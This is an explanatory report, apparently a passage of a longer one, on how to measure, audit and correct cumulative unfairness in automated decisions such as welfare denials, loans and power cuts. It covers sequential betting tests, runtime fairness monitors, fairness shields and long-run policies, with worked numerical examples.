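To measure equal opportunity, the formula counts only people who merit approval. Whether the bank acted unfairly depends on why the red applicants applied when it was rejecting everyone. If the bank tightened its rules because they were applying, the total shows discrimination that isn't visible in the separate rounds. If it ran out of money that month by coincidence, the case against it is weaker.

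Adding up can also hide a gap. Suppose another office denies more applications in busy months:

| Months | Denials in A | Denials in B |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 50 of 500 (10%) | 72 of 600 (12%) |
| Busy | 150 of 500 (30%) | 108 of 300 (36%) |
| All | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |

Group B's denial rate is a fifth higher than Group A's in both quiet and busy months, but their overall rates match because a larger share of B's applications arrives in quiet months, when denial rates are lower. An office that reported only the overall rates would miss this gap, so it should publish them beside the monthly rates.

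### Choosing the period and the unit

Alamdari and colleagues use an example of 80,000 vaccine doses to show how much the measurement period matters. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to one country for two months, then 20,000 a month to another for the next two. A second plan sends 10,000 a month to each country for four months. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses under either plan. But two months into the first plan, one country has 40,000 and the other has none, which could lead to deaths.

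They therefore distinguish long-term fairness, judged at the end, from "periodic" fairness, judged at fixed intervals, and "anytime" fairness, judged at every step. One of their measures adds up how far each country is from the average at each check. Under the first plan, the second country is behind by 10,000 doses, then 20,000, then 10,000, then zero, for a total of 40,000, compared with zero under the second plan.

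In the benefits example with random denials, a longer period shrinks the ratio between the groups but widens the difference:

| Period | Share of A with three or more denials | Share of B with three or more denials | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.10% | 0.17% | 1.7 |
| One year | 11.1% | 16.7% | 1.5 |
| Two years | 44% | 56% | 1.3 |

The date a count starts also affects the total. Someone who is denied four monthly payments from November to February has two denials in each calendar year and never reaches a threshold of three. A rolling twelve-month count would include all four.

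The timing of an audit can also make its result misleading. Biega and colleagues simulated rankings of 100 equally relevant people in which the top person got all the attention. The system rotated who was on top, so unfairness fell to zero after every 100th ranking, but not in between. In another test, on a question-and-answer site, each person appeared in few rankings, so the system needed longer to even out their attention.

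The unit of measurement can also hide a burden. If two people in one household each lose two payments, neither reaches a threshold of three, but the household has lost four. If the 120 people in B who lose every payment all live in one district where 200 of B's members live, 60% of B's members there get nothing, although the figure for B as a whole is 12%. Michigan's utility regulator tracks performance by areas as small as a ZIP code or census tract, according to *State Spotlight on Resilience*, a publication of NARUC, the US association of utility regulators.

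### Choosing what to divide by and how to weigh harms

*Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (Fang, Wang and Ding, 2024) calculates the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from the share of demand cut in each place. In the paper's simulation of a power shortage, the largest cut fell on a point in the grid with a demand of 188 megawatts, which kept much of its power. Another point, with a demand of only 30 megawatts, lost less electricity but almost all of its supply, so it counts as worse off under this measure.

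The denominator also matters when measuring the effort people spend to reverse a decision. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the usual measure for averaging this effort only over people who were denied. Suppose that correcting a denial takes four hours in either group. The groups are then equal by the usual measure. The paper instead multiplies the average by each group's denial rate. With monthly denial rates of 10% in A and 12% in B, this gives 0.4 hours a month per member of A and 0.48 per member of B, or 4.8 and 5.8 hours a year.

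They also propose a "social burden" that counts only people who deserved a favorable decision, which can change the result considerably. Suppose 800 people in each group are entitled to the benefit every month, and 30 of A's 100 denials and 60 of B's 120 are mistakes. B then has 1.2 times as many denials as A but twice as many wrongful ones. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* makes the same distinction. Equalizing the harm gives demographic parity if every rejection counts as a harm, and a version of equal opportunity if only mistaken rejections count.

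Different kinds of harm need weights before anyone can add them. Suppose the office also freezes 300 bank accounts in A and 200 in B during the year. If a freeze counts the same as a denial, A's total is 1,500 and B's is 1,640. If a freeze counts as five denials, the totals are 2,700 and 2,440. A has the heavier burden whenever a freeze counts as more than 2.4 denials. No formula can settle the right weight, but the office can publish this threshold so that readers can decide whether they would weight a freeze above or below it.

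Harm may also grow faster than the number of denials, since savings can cover one missed payment but not twelve. If harm rises with the square of a person's denials, A's average harm over the year is 2.5 when denials are random and 14.4 when the same people lose every payment. A count of denials misses this difference because the total is the same in both cases.

### Compared with what?

The office could compare the groups with each other, with what their members need, or with what would have happened without the system. B is worse off by the first standard, but not by the second if exactly 10% of A and 12% of B are ineligible each month and the office makes no mistakes. In that case, every denial follows the rules, so anyone who objects would have to object to the rules themselves.

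For the third comparison, suppose that staff deciding by hand used to deny 11% of A and 16% of B each month. Since the office introduced the software, B's average has fallen from 1.92 denials a year to 1.44 and the monthly gap has shrunk from five points to two, so B is better off than before but still worse off than A. However, old records are a good guide to what would have happened without the software only if the applicants and the rules have otherwise stayed the same.

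As with the range in the power-shutoff program, the office could close its gap without helping anyone, by denying 12% of A. A's members would then lose 240 more payments a year, so the office should report each group's burden as well as the difference.

### Missing group data

Many organizations don't know which groups people belong to. Gohar and colleagues say that long-term fairness without demographic data remains largely unexplored, although privacy laws often limit access to such data. The Gini coefficient and the overall share of people above a burden threshold don't require group data, but they can show only that some people bear a heavy burden, not which groups those people belong to.

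Partial data on group membership can leave a wide range of possible answers. Suppose denials are random and only 400 of the 1,000 people in each group state their group. About 67 of the 400 in B have three or more denials, and so do about 167 of the 1,200 people whose group is unknown. B's share with three or more denials is about 7% if none of those 167 belong to B, and about 23% if all of them do. The range for A is 4% to 21%, so the records alone don't establish which group is worse off. The office could narrow these ranges by assuming that people who state their group are typical, but people who distrust the office may be less willing to answer.

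Auditors sometimes estimate group membership from names or addresses. If the estimates are right for 80% of each group and the errors are unrelated to denials, the shares with three or more denials appear to be 12.2% and 15.6%. The measured gap is 3.4 points instead of the true 5.6. Other errors can exaggerate a gap. If the office denies many payments in a district where most people belong to B, an estimate from addresses may label A's members there as B and add their denials to B's total.

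### Small groups and people who come and go

*Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 work on autonomous systems, notes that group measures can't be expected to hold over a few decisions. If B had only 20 members and denials were random, the chance that two or fewer members got three denials would be about one in three. B's share would then be at most 10%, below A's expected 11.1%. Twelve months of data provide 240 decisions about B, but if the same people lose every payment, those decisions add little information about the group beyond the first 20.

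A harmful system can look better when the people it harms leave. Suppose the office always denies the same people, and half of the 120 in B give up after June. From July, it denies 60 of the remaining 940 people, or 6.4%, so B appears to fare better than A. Even B's total for the year falls to 1.08 denials per original member, below A's 1.2, because people who have left can't lose more payments. But 12% of the people on B's January list had at least three denials. The office should therefore keep everyone on that list in its calculations and report departures as a separate outcome.

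New arrivals cause the opposite problem. Kumar and Yeoh imagine that Alice receives goods alone for ten rounds before Bob joins. A system that balances their full totals would give everything to Bob until he caught up, which may be unfair to Alice. If the system shared out power cuts instead, a newcomer would start with a tally of zero and might get every new cut. Kumar and Yeoh propose discounting the past, so that what Alice received before Bob arrived counts for less and less and she starts receiving goods again sooner.

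### What each measure needs

| Measure | Question it answers | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Total burden per person | How much does the average member of each group bear? | All harms by group, and the size of each group |
| End-to-end impact ratio | Does one group reach the final result less often? | Everyone who started, with their group and final result |
| Share above a harm threshold | How many people in each group bear too much? | Each person's linked decisions and group |
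| Cumulative disparity | How large have the gaps been across all periods? | Each group's rates in every period |
| Discounted tally | Who has borne the most recently? | Dated harms for each person or place |
| Gini coefficient | Do a few people bear most of the burden? | Each person's total, without group data |
| Distance between distributions | Do the groups' totals differ, even if their averages match? | Each person's total and group |
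| Fairness over repeated rankings | Has each person's attention matched their relevance over time? | Every ranking, the relevance scores and the attention each position gets |

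## How can an overseer tell a growing gap from chance while decisions continue?

The welfare office could calculate its measures once the year was over. To catch a burden before it builds up, an overseer such as a regulator or an outside auditor has to judge the records as they come in. An early gap between two groups may be the start of a pattern or only chance.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

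If an organization treats two groups equally, an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. That figure holds for one test on a fixed amount of data. If the overseer repeats the test as data accumulate and stops at the first alarm, the risk rises. Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a drug trial before it ends, and *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, from 1978, gives figures for it:

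| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Ten tests on ten separate sets of data would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Repeated checks of one growing set share much of their data, so the risk rises more slowly. It still rises with each check, and according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, a false alarm is inevitable if the checks go on forever.

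One audit a year, using only that year's data, keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% a year, but a gap that opens in January may go unnoticed until the following January. The overseer could instead check often and allow a smaller risk each time, such as 2.5% at the first check, 1.25% at the second and half as much at each later one. The total risk stays below 5%, but the tenth check is allowed only about 0.005%, so the overseer would need very strong evidence to detect a gap that opens late.

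### Betting against equal treatment

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a sequential test, which an overseer can check after every new decision without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. It works like a game:

1. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1.
2. Before each pair of decisions, one from group A and one from group B, she chooses a bet between −0.5 and 0.5. A positive bet means she expects the lender to favor A, and a negative one means she expects it to favor B.
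3. The lender decides. The difference in outcome is 1 if it accepts only A's applicant, −1 if it accepts only B's, and 0 if it treats both the same.
4. Her new stake is the old stake × (1 + bet × difference).
5. If the stake ever reaches 20, the overseer raises an alarm.

With a bet of 0.2, the stake rises from 1 to 1.2 if the lender accepts only A's applicant. If the lender accepts only B's applicant in the next pair, the stake falls to 0.96.

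If the lender treats the groups equally, wins and losses are equally likely, so the gambler's expected stake after a pair is the same as her stake before it, whatever she bets. Since she starts with 1, no plan for when to stop can raise her expected stake above 1. If she had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, stopping there would give her an expected stake above 1 (5% of 20), which is impossible. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the overseer looks. This result is called Ville's inequality. To limit the risk to 1%, the overseer would set the alarm at 100.

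Suppose the lender accepts 50% of A's applicants and 40% of B's. The gambler then wins 30% of the pairs (0.5 × 0.6), loses 20% (0.5 × 0.4) and breaks even on the rest. The best fixed bet is 0.2. After 300 pairs she will typically have won 90 and lost 60, which brings her stake to about 20.5. The alarm therefore takes roughly 300 pairs on average, but about one run in ten takes more than 600.

If the rates are 50% and 45%, the best fixed bet is 0.1 and the alarm takes roughly 1,200 pairs to go off. Halving the gap about quadruples the wait, because the gambler's advantage on each pair is half as large and she can safely bet only half as much on it. At ten pairs per working day, the alarm would go off after about six weeks with the larger gap and 24 weeks with the smaller one.

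A real overseer doesn't know the gap in advance, so Chugg and colleagues have the gambler base her bets on the results so far. Her first bet is zero, and later bets lean toward whichever group has been doing better. This method takes longer to detect a gap than the best fixed bet, but it works whichever group the lender favors.

Learning also helps if the gap opens late. A gambler who kept betting 0.2 through 300 pairs of equal treatment would typically see her stake shrink to about 0.05. If B's acceptance rate then fell from 50% to 40%, she would need about 600 more pairs to reach 20, instead of the 300 she would have needed with her original stake. A gambler who learns bets little while the results are even, so she has more left when the gap opens. But if the gap closes before the stake reaches 20, the alarm may never sound.

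Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with an ordinary one on credit, census and health insurance data. When they repeated the ordinary test without correction, it sometimes detected unfair models sooner than the betting test, but only at settings that also gave false alarms for about half of the fair models. With the shrinking allowance, the ordinary test was usually slower.

### Small gaps, small groups and many groups

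An overseer who wants to ignore small gaps can use a version of the betting test in which the gambler plays two games, one for each direction, and subtracts the tolerated gap from the difference in outcome. The alarm level doubles to 40 because either game can trigger the alarm. With a tolerance of five percentage points and the best fixed bet, detecting a gap between acceptance rates of 50% and 40% would take about 1,450 pairs. Detecting a gap between 50% and 44%, which is one point over the tolerance, would take more than 36,000.

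The smaller group limits how fast evidence arrives. Suppose a lender gets 20 applications from A for every one from B. The gambler can bet only when someone from B applies, and she then compares that decision with the average of the decisions about A since her last bet. Using the average makes each bet more informative, but it doesn't let her bet more often.

With more than two groups, Chugg and colleagues put them in a row and test each group against the next. Six groups require five games, and the alarm level rises from 20 to 100. Detecting a gap between acceptance rates of 50% and 40% in neighboring groups would take about 460 pairs, instead of 300. Testing only neighbors can be much slower when the rates fall in small steps. If the six groups' rates are 50%, 48%, 46%, 44%, 42% and 40%, the first and last differ by ten points, but each game tests a gap of only two points, so the alarm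 could take thousands of pairs.

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) looks for faster ways to combine evidence from many groups. Each group has a stake that grows if the system's results for that group depart from a set standard. Under the usual correction for ten groups, the overseer raises the alarm when any one stake reaches 200. The overseer could instead average the ten stakes or multiply them, and raise the alarm when the result reaches 20.

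Averaging the stakes works well when the problem affects one group. If one stake is 200 and the other nine are each 0.5, the average is just over 20, but the product is less than 1. When the problem is widespread, multiplying the stakes works well. If all ten are 1.4, the average is 1.4, but the product is about 29. However, multiplying requires the groups' results to be independent.

An overseer can't know beforehand which kind of problem will appear, so Bharti and colleagues recommend tracking the midpoint between the average and the product. In both examples the midpoint would still be below 20, so the alarm would come slightly later than with the better of the two measures. In simulations with 250 groups, the midpoint triggered an alarm within about 50 rounds when three-quarters of the groups had a problem. When only about 1% did, the midpoint was about as fast as the average, while the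 product had triggered no alarm after 1,000 rounds.

### Estimating a gap that keeps changing

The gambler's stake grows even if the gap stays the same, so a rising stake doesn't mean the gap is widening. To find out whether it is, the overseer needs to compare estimates from different times. If the gap was between 2 and 6 points in January and between 8 and 12 in December, it has grown.

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents programs that produce such estimates after every event. One tracks the difference between two groups' average credit scores while a bank's loans are changing those scores. A simple average of the scores seen so far would be out of date, so the program corrects each score for the changes since the start.

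Suppose a group has 100 members, and a default lowers the borrower's score by 100 points and therefore the group's average by one. Three members apply for loans in turn, with scores of 600, 640 and 620, and the first two each default before the next member applies. The program adds to each score the points the group's average had already lost, which gives 600, 641 and 622. The average of these, 621, is its estimate of the group's starting average. Subtracting the two points lost since then gives a current estimate of 619. The program does the same for the other group and reports a range for the difference between them. With four times as many observations, the range is half as wide.

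In a simulation, the range contained the true difference throughout. A simulated bank that only maximized profit ended up with a smaller gap in credit scores than one that enforced equal opportunity.

The program needs information about how much each repayment or default changes a score, but not about how the bank makes its decisions. In the lending example, it also assumes that applicants are a random sample of their group. If people with low scores stop applying, the estimate for their group will be too high, and the program could miss the kind of harm it is meant to detect.

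### Past outcomes and the current process

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish the fairness of past outcomes from the fairness of the current process. Suppose a lender approves 50% of group A's applicants all year. It approves 60% of group B's applicants until the end of June and 40% after that, with equal numbers of B applicants in each half. Over the year, the lender approves 50% of each group, but its current process approves B's applicants at a rate ten percentage points lower than A's.

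An overseer with complete records can measure a cumulative burden exactly by counting past outcomes, without a statistical test. The overseer has to account for chance when judging whether the process itself favors one group, and therefore whether the burden is likely to keep growing.

Cano and colleagues also distinguish two guarantees a monitor can give. A "pointwise" guarantee of 95% means the range has a 95% chance of being right at any given moment. If the monitor runs forever, it will almost surely be wrong at some point. A "uniform" guarantee of 95% means there is a 95% chance that the range is never wrong. The uniform guarantee needs wider ranges. For an approval rate that never changes, their formulas give a margin of 4.3 points after 1,000 decisions with the pointwise guarantee and 9.4 points with the uniform one.

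The credit-score monitor has only a pointwise guarantee, which covers each check on its own but not the whole series of checks. An overseer who raised an alarm the first time the monitor's range excluded zero would therefore still have the problem that repeated checks make a false alarm more likely.

### Auditors who see only the decisions

Outside auditors often can't inspect a model or its training data, but they can submit cases and see what the model decides. Each query may cost money. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tests how many queries such an auditor needs to judge whether a gap exceeds five percentage points, a tolerance the researchers chose themselves and not a legal limit.

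After each query, the method finds the gap above five points that best fits the decisions so far, and the gap at or below five points that best fits them. If the first fits at least 16 times as well as the second, the auditor declares a violation. If the second fits at least 4.75 times as well as the first, the auditor declares the model compliant. Otherwise the audit continues until it reaches 4,000 queries or runs out of cases.

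Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried this on four models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and compared the results for women and men. They ran each audit 20 times, with the cases in a different order each time.

| Measure | True gap (points) | Average queries | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
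| Demographic parity | 17.1 | 215 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Demographic parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Demographic parity | 8.9 | 2,412 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Equal opportunity | 8.2 | 2,492 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.9 | 1,257 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Large violations were easy to find, but two models with equal-opportunity gaps about three points over the limit usually got no verdict. A regulator who treated "no verdict" as a pass would have let those models through in most audits. Wrong verdicts were rare, but the method doesn't guarantee a particular error rate, because its alarm levels come from a simpler kind of test.

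Equal opportunity was harder to audit partly because the audit could use only people who actually earned more than $50,000, which left fewer cases. The auditor also has to know who those people are. An auditor of a lender would have to know which applicants would have repaid, which is again the problem of selective labels.

When the auditor could see the model's raw internal scores as well as its decisions, the average number of queries needed to detect the 9.2-point gap fell from 2,349 to 708. But that audit tests for a gap in scores, which can differ from the gap in decisions. It also did not consistently reduce the number of queries when testing for equal opportunity.

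### Using complaints as evidence

An overseer who can't query the system may still receive complaints about it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses sequential tests to check whether a group's share of complaints exceeds its share of the people the system serves.

Groups may differ in how readily they complain, so the overseer has to assume a limit on that difference. Suppose group B makes up 10% of applicants but files 17.5% of complaints, 1.75 times its share. If B files at most 1.25 times as many complaints as average for the same harm, its rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 ÷ 1.25).

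Dai and colleagues simulated complaints using 2019 data from three large US mortgage lenders, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They allowed a 10% risk of a false alarm. If everyone who was refused complained, a betting test needed an average of 519 complaints to find a group with more than 1.2 times its expected share of complaints. Members of the first group found were, on average, 1.65 times as likely as applicants overall to be refused despite having little debt relative to their income. Raising the cut-off from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the number of complaints needed to 9,977.

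They also ran the betting test on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. With a cut-off of twice the expected share, it would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. An overseer at the time would have had to pick it out from many others, or test them all and wait longer.

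Complaints can reveal a pattern only if someone combines them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) notes that many reporting systems aren't designed to do this and appear to have had little effect beyond the individual reports.

### What an alarm can't show

An alarm is evidence that two groups' results differ, but not of what caused the difference. If A's applicants have higher incomes than B's, a lender that applies the same income rule to everyone will set off the alarm. The overseer could compare only applicants with similar incomes, which would show whether income explains the gap but not whether the income rule is justified.

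The 5% limit on false alarms also depends on each pair of decisions adding new information. If the welfare office denies the same people every month, a small difference that arose by chance in January will recur in February and March, and the gambler will win on it each time as if it were new evidence. To avoid this, the office could count each person only once.

None of these tests can find a gap for a group that the records don't identify. The vaccine reports in the study by Dai and colleagues included age and sex but not race, so the test could not have found a racial difference in side effects.

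Harm spread over several organizations can also go undetected. Suppose ten lenders each decide on 100 pairs of applicants a year, and each accepts 50% of group A and 40% of group B. An alarm that takes 300 pairs to detect this gap would go off after about three years at any one lender, but in less than four months if the lenders pooled their records. The pooled acceptance rates still wouldn't show whether all ten lenders refused the same people.

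Dai and colleagues report that health authorities have used sequential tests to watch for harm from vaccines and medical devices. Chugg, Henzinger, Bharti, Pitsiorlas, Dai and their colleagues tested their fairness monitors on stored data or in simulations, but none of them reports running one on a live system that makes decisions about people. So it is unclear how often these monitors would raise an alarm in practice, or how an organization would respond.

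## Can a system correct an imbalance as it builds up, and at what cost?

An alarm can alert an overseer to a gap between groups, but the gap stays until someone changes the decisions. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) proposed a program, called a fairness shield, that monitors a system as it runs and changes some of its decisions to keep the gap within a limit.

Suppose a lender has reviewed 500 applicants from each of two groups, and the gap between their approval rates may not exceed 10 percentage points. It approved 250 from group A (50%) and 175 from group B (35%). To stay within the limit, it would have had to approve 25 more applicants from group B, for a rate of 40%.

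If the lender turns on a shield now, with 100 more applicants from each group due before the period ends, the shield has to raise B's approval rate quickly. Without the shield, the lender would approve 35 of the next 100 people from B, for a total of 210 out of 600. B needs 240 approvals to reach 40%, so the shield has to approve 65 of those 100 people. They would then be approved more often than A's latest applicants, half of whom get a loan, while the people from B whom the lender turned away earlier would get nothing.

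This objection is weaker when the same people or places face the decision again. The rolling correction of power shutoffs, for example, spares the places that have already lost the most power, but a refused loan applicant may never apply again.

The shield could also meet the limit by refusing 30 more people from A, which would lower A's approval rate to 45% and help nobody in B. If every change has the same cost, the total cost is the same as for approving 30 more people from B. The lender can discourage these refusals by setting a higher cost for turning an approval into a refusal.

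### Planning backward from the end of the period

For each applicant, the shield needs the person's group, the decision the software recommends and the cost of changing it. That cost might be higher for a clear case than for a borderline one. The shield also counts how many people from each group have applied and how many it has approved.

To find the changes with the lowest expected cost, the program starts at the end of the period. It assigns no additional cost to a final gap within the limit and an infinite cost to one over it. It then works backward one applicant at a time, comparing the expected cost of keeping each decision with that of changing it.

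Suppose the approval rates for groups A and B may differ by at most 20 percentage points, and the lender has approved five of A's ten applicants and two of B's first eight. Two more people from B will apply, so B needs at least one more approval to reach 30%. The software has a 40% chance of approving each of them, and changing a decision normally carries a penalty of 1.

- If B still needs an approval when the last person applies, the shield has to approve that person. There is a 60% chance that this means changing a refusal, so the expected cost is 0.6.
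- If the software refuses the person before that, the shield can change the decision at a cost of 1 or keep it and face an expected cost of 0.6. It keeps the refusal.
- If that person is a borderline case and the change costs only 0.3, the shield approves them immediately.

The program can use the same plan for all histories with the same counts, because they leave it with the same options. For demographic parity over 100 applicants, the calculation took about one second.

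The shield also needs a forecast of who will apply and what the software will recommend. A poor forecast makes the shield's changes more disruptive than necessary, but the shield still keeps the imbalance within the limit.

When the shield plans for a deadline, an applicant's result can depend on the date. If B still needs one approval on the last day of the period, the shield will approve the final applicant from B, however weak the application, but it might let the software refuse an identical applicant the next morning.

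The guarantee also has to hold for every order in which people might apply. If the first 99 of 100 applicants come from A and the last comes from B, B's approval rate will be either 0% or 100%. To keep the gap between the groups' approval rates within 10 points, the shield must already have approved at most nine or at least 90 of the 99. It may therefore have to override many sensible decisions about applicants from A in case one person from B applies at the end.

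### How much accuracy the guarantee costs

Cano and colleagues tested shields on four standard datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending, with limits from 5 to 20 points. In single-period tests, classifiers without a shield broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, while classifiers with a shield never broke it.

With a limit of 10 points, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 9% on every dataset. The reduction from enforcing equal opportunity varied much more, from about 2% on the bank data to more than 50% on a set of German credit records. The classifiers for the German data had been right about three-quarters of the time, so a loss that large made them less accurate than coin tosses.

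One likely reason is that equal opportunity counts only people who merit a favorable decision, and the shield receives that information only after each decision. It has to account for many possible outcomes, most of which never happen.

A looser limit lowers accuracy less. In a later version of the tests in *Towards Responsible AI*, raising the limit from 15 to 20 points cut the largest losses in accuracy from about 50% to 38%. Shields also tended to lower accuracy less when developers had already trained the classifier to be fair, because the shields had fewer decisions to change. Accuracy here means agreement with the labels in the data, which may themselves be biased, so some of the measured loss may not be real.

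### Why fair periods can add up to an unfair total

A shield that resets each period can meet its limit every time and still let a large gap build up if the groups apply at different times. The bank in Xu and colleagues' example would have stayed within such a shield's limit in both rounds, although it refused nearly all the red applicants overall.

Cano and colleagues compared three designs over ten periods of 50 applicants. The first starts afresh each period. The second keeps both groups' approval rates inside a fixed band, such as 40% to 50%. If the rates stay in the band every period, the overall rates must be in it too. The third starts each period with a new plan that takes all past decisions into account.

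| Design | Runs within the limit, demographic parity | Runs within the limit, equal opportunity | Accuracy lost, demographic parity with a 10-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start afresh | 95.7% | 100% | 2.0% to 8.5% |
| Fixed band | 83.1% | 56.4% | 6.0% to 11.9% |
| New plan each period | 100% | 100% | 0.5% to 2.1% |

The fixed band works only if enough people from each group apply. A band ten points wide needs at least ten applicants from each group every period, because approval rates in small groups move in large steps. A group of three, for example, can only have a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Once enough applicants are no longer assured, the shield stops intervening until the next period. In the tests, only 43.8% of runs for demographic parity and 4.1% for equal opportunity had enough applicants from each group.

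Making a new plan each period gave the best results and comes closest to controlling the cumulative burden, because an early gap remains part of the total. It takes more computing while the system is running, so it may suit a bank better than a website that has to choose advertisements instantly. Its guarantee also holds only under certain conditions. For equal opportunity, only about half of the test runs met those conditions, although every run ended within the limit.

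### Smaller corrections at random

The shields in *Energy Shields for Fairness* (May 2026) keep the gap between groups within a tolerated range with high probability after a starting period, and guarantee that it eventually settles inside a narrower target range. They do not guarantee that the gap will be within range on fixed dates.

When a decision would widen the gap, an energy shield reverses it with a probability that rises with the size of the gap. One suitable formula is:

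chance of reversal = 1 − e^(−25 × gap²)

The chance is 6% when the gap is 5 points, 22% at 10 points and 63% at 20. If the lender's own approval rates stayed at 50% and 35%, this shield would reduce the gap to about 5.8 points in the long run. Out of every 1,000 applicants in each group, it would approve 52 people from B whom the lender would have refused, and refuse 40 people from A whom the lender would have approved.

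If the lender let the shield change only refusals, nobody in A would lose a loan because of it. The gap would then settle at about 7.2 points, with 78 extra approvals per 1,000 applicants from B. Protecting A this way leaves a slightly larger gap and requires the lender to make more loans that its software had marked for refusal.

The researchers tested 18 combinations of dataset, group and classifier. They set the energy shields to allow a gap of up to 15 points during a run, with a long-run target of 7.5 or less. After 500 people, the average gap was 2.6 points, compared with 7.2 for the older shield that makes a new plan each period. The energy shields changed about 25 decisions per run, and the older ones changed about six. But the older shields were only set to keep the gap within 15 points, so the energy shields made the extra changes to meet a stricter goal.

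The long-run guarantee puts no limit on how long the gap takes to reach the target. For one classifier on the German credit data, the average gap between men and women was still 9.5 points after 500 people. The guarantee also holds only if the underlying approval rates don't change. If they do, a strong enough shield can still keep the gap within a range, but it can't make the gap settle at a chosen value.

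Because the corrections are spread out, an applicant's result depends less on a deadline and more on luck, since two identical people who apply on the same day can get different answers.

### Policies designed for the long run

Neither kind of shield accounts for how decisions affect people. For example, the lender's shield could meet its limit by approving 30 more people who each have a 60% chance of repaying. Under the assumptions of the 2018 lending simulation, each of those loans would lower the borrower's expected score by 15 points, leaving the group worse off.

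Designers can try to account for these effects by planning a policy for the long run. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023) first choose the state they want the population to reach, such as the same distribution of credit scores in both groups. They then look for a fixed policy that leads there from any starting point.

Suppose people have either good or poor credit. In group A, 20% of those with poor credit move up each year and 10% of those with good credit move down, so the share with good credit settles at two thirds (20 ÷ 30). In group B, the same percentage move down but only 10% move up, so the share settles at half. If a lender finds a policy that raises B's upward rate to 20%, B's share will eventually reach two thirds as well.

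Closing the gap can take years. If 30% of group B's members have good credit at the start, 41% will after one year and about 60% after five. In the meantime, B's members would still bear the burden of the gap, even though the policy is working as planned.

To find such a policy, the lender needs enough data to estimate how people's scores change after each kind of decision, and those patterns must not change later. For example, if only 15% of B's members with poor credit moved up each year, the share would settle at 60% instead of two thirds. Rateike and colleagues simulated how different targets would affect each group along the way. Their approach has an advantage in that the policy stays the same, so an applicant's result doesn't depend on how close a deadline is.

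Yin and colleagues' program learns how people respond from live decisions, so nobody has to know this in advance. It is designed to keep both its losses and the cumulative disparity low as it learns. But it needs to observe the current state of the population, including how many people in each group are qualified, and a lender doesn't normally know whether the people it refuses are qualified.

Under certain assumptions, the excess disparity provably grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds of learning. If it reached 10 units after 100 rounds, growth at this rate would take it to 100 units after 10,000 rounds. The average per round would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, but people who encountered the system early would bear more than their share of the harm.

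In simulations, policies that considered only the current round could drive the two groups' qualification rates apart, even with a penalty for unequal approvals. The learning programs moved both groups toward high qualification rates. In one artificial setting, approving many people at first brought better immediate results but left fewer people qualified later, and the program learned to give up the early gain. In another setting, a program that put more weight on fairness over time reduced the total disparity but increased the total loss.

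Yin and colleagues acknowledge that truly validating such a method requires using it on real people, which they call "practically and ethically fraught". The method here uses reinforcement learning, which Gohar and colleagues say needs large amounts of data and is often unsuitable for real-world use.

Another option is to test a classifier for delayed harm before anyone uses it. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) uses records of what happened to people after earlier decisions to estimate what a new classifier would do to them. If the evidence that a classifier would avoid such harm doesn't reach the chosen level of confidence, the program doesn't return one. In experiments, the method reduced long-term unfairness. It doesn't need a model of how people respond, but it needs records of comparable decisions, which a lender that has never lent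 to people with thin credit files wouldn't have.

### Changing the rule itself

All the shields and some of the long-run policies use an applicant's group to make a decision, which may be unlawful. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A shield that turns a refusal into an approval because the applicant is Black could be challenged on similar grounds, even if it is meant to reduce a gap.

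The problem doesn't arise in every case. In an example from Cano and colleagues, a customer service team needs speakers of two languages, so the characteristic that defines the groups is also a skill the job requires. A power company that rotates outages between districts groups people by location, which discrimination law doesn't usually protect, although location can be closely linked to race.

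An organization can also use group data to find the cause of a gap and then change the rule for everyone. Suppose the lender requires applicants to have lived at the same address for two years, and finds that this is a weak predictor of repayment. Dropping the requirement would add 10 approvals among the 500 applicants from A and 40 among the 500 from B. The approval rates would then be 52% and 43%, a gap within the 10-point limit.

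This change requires 50 more approvals instead of 25, but nobody in A loses a loan, the result doesn't depend on the date, and the lender doesn't consider anyone's group when deciding on an application. The change works only if the lender can find a requirement that widens the gap and serves little purpose. The rule that put Hillside's water pipes second had a benefit, so changing it would make others wait longer.

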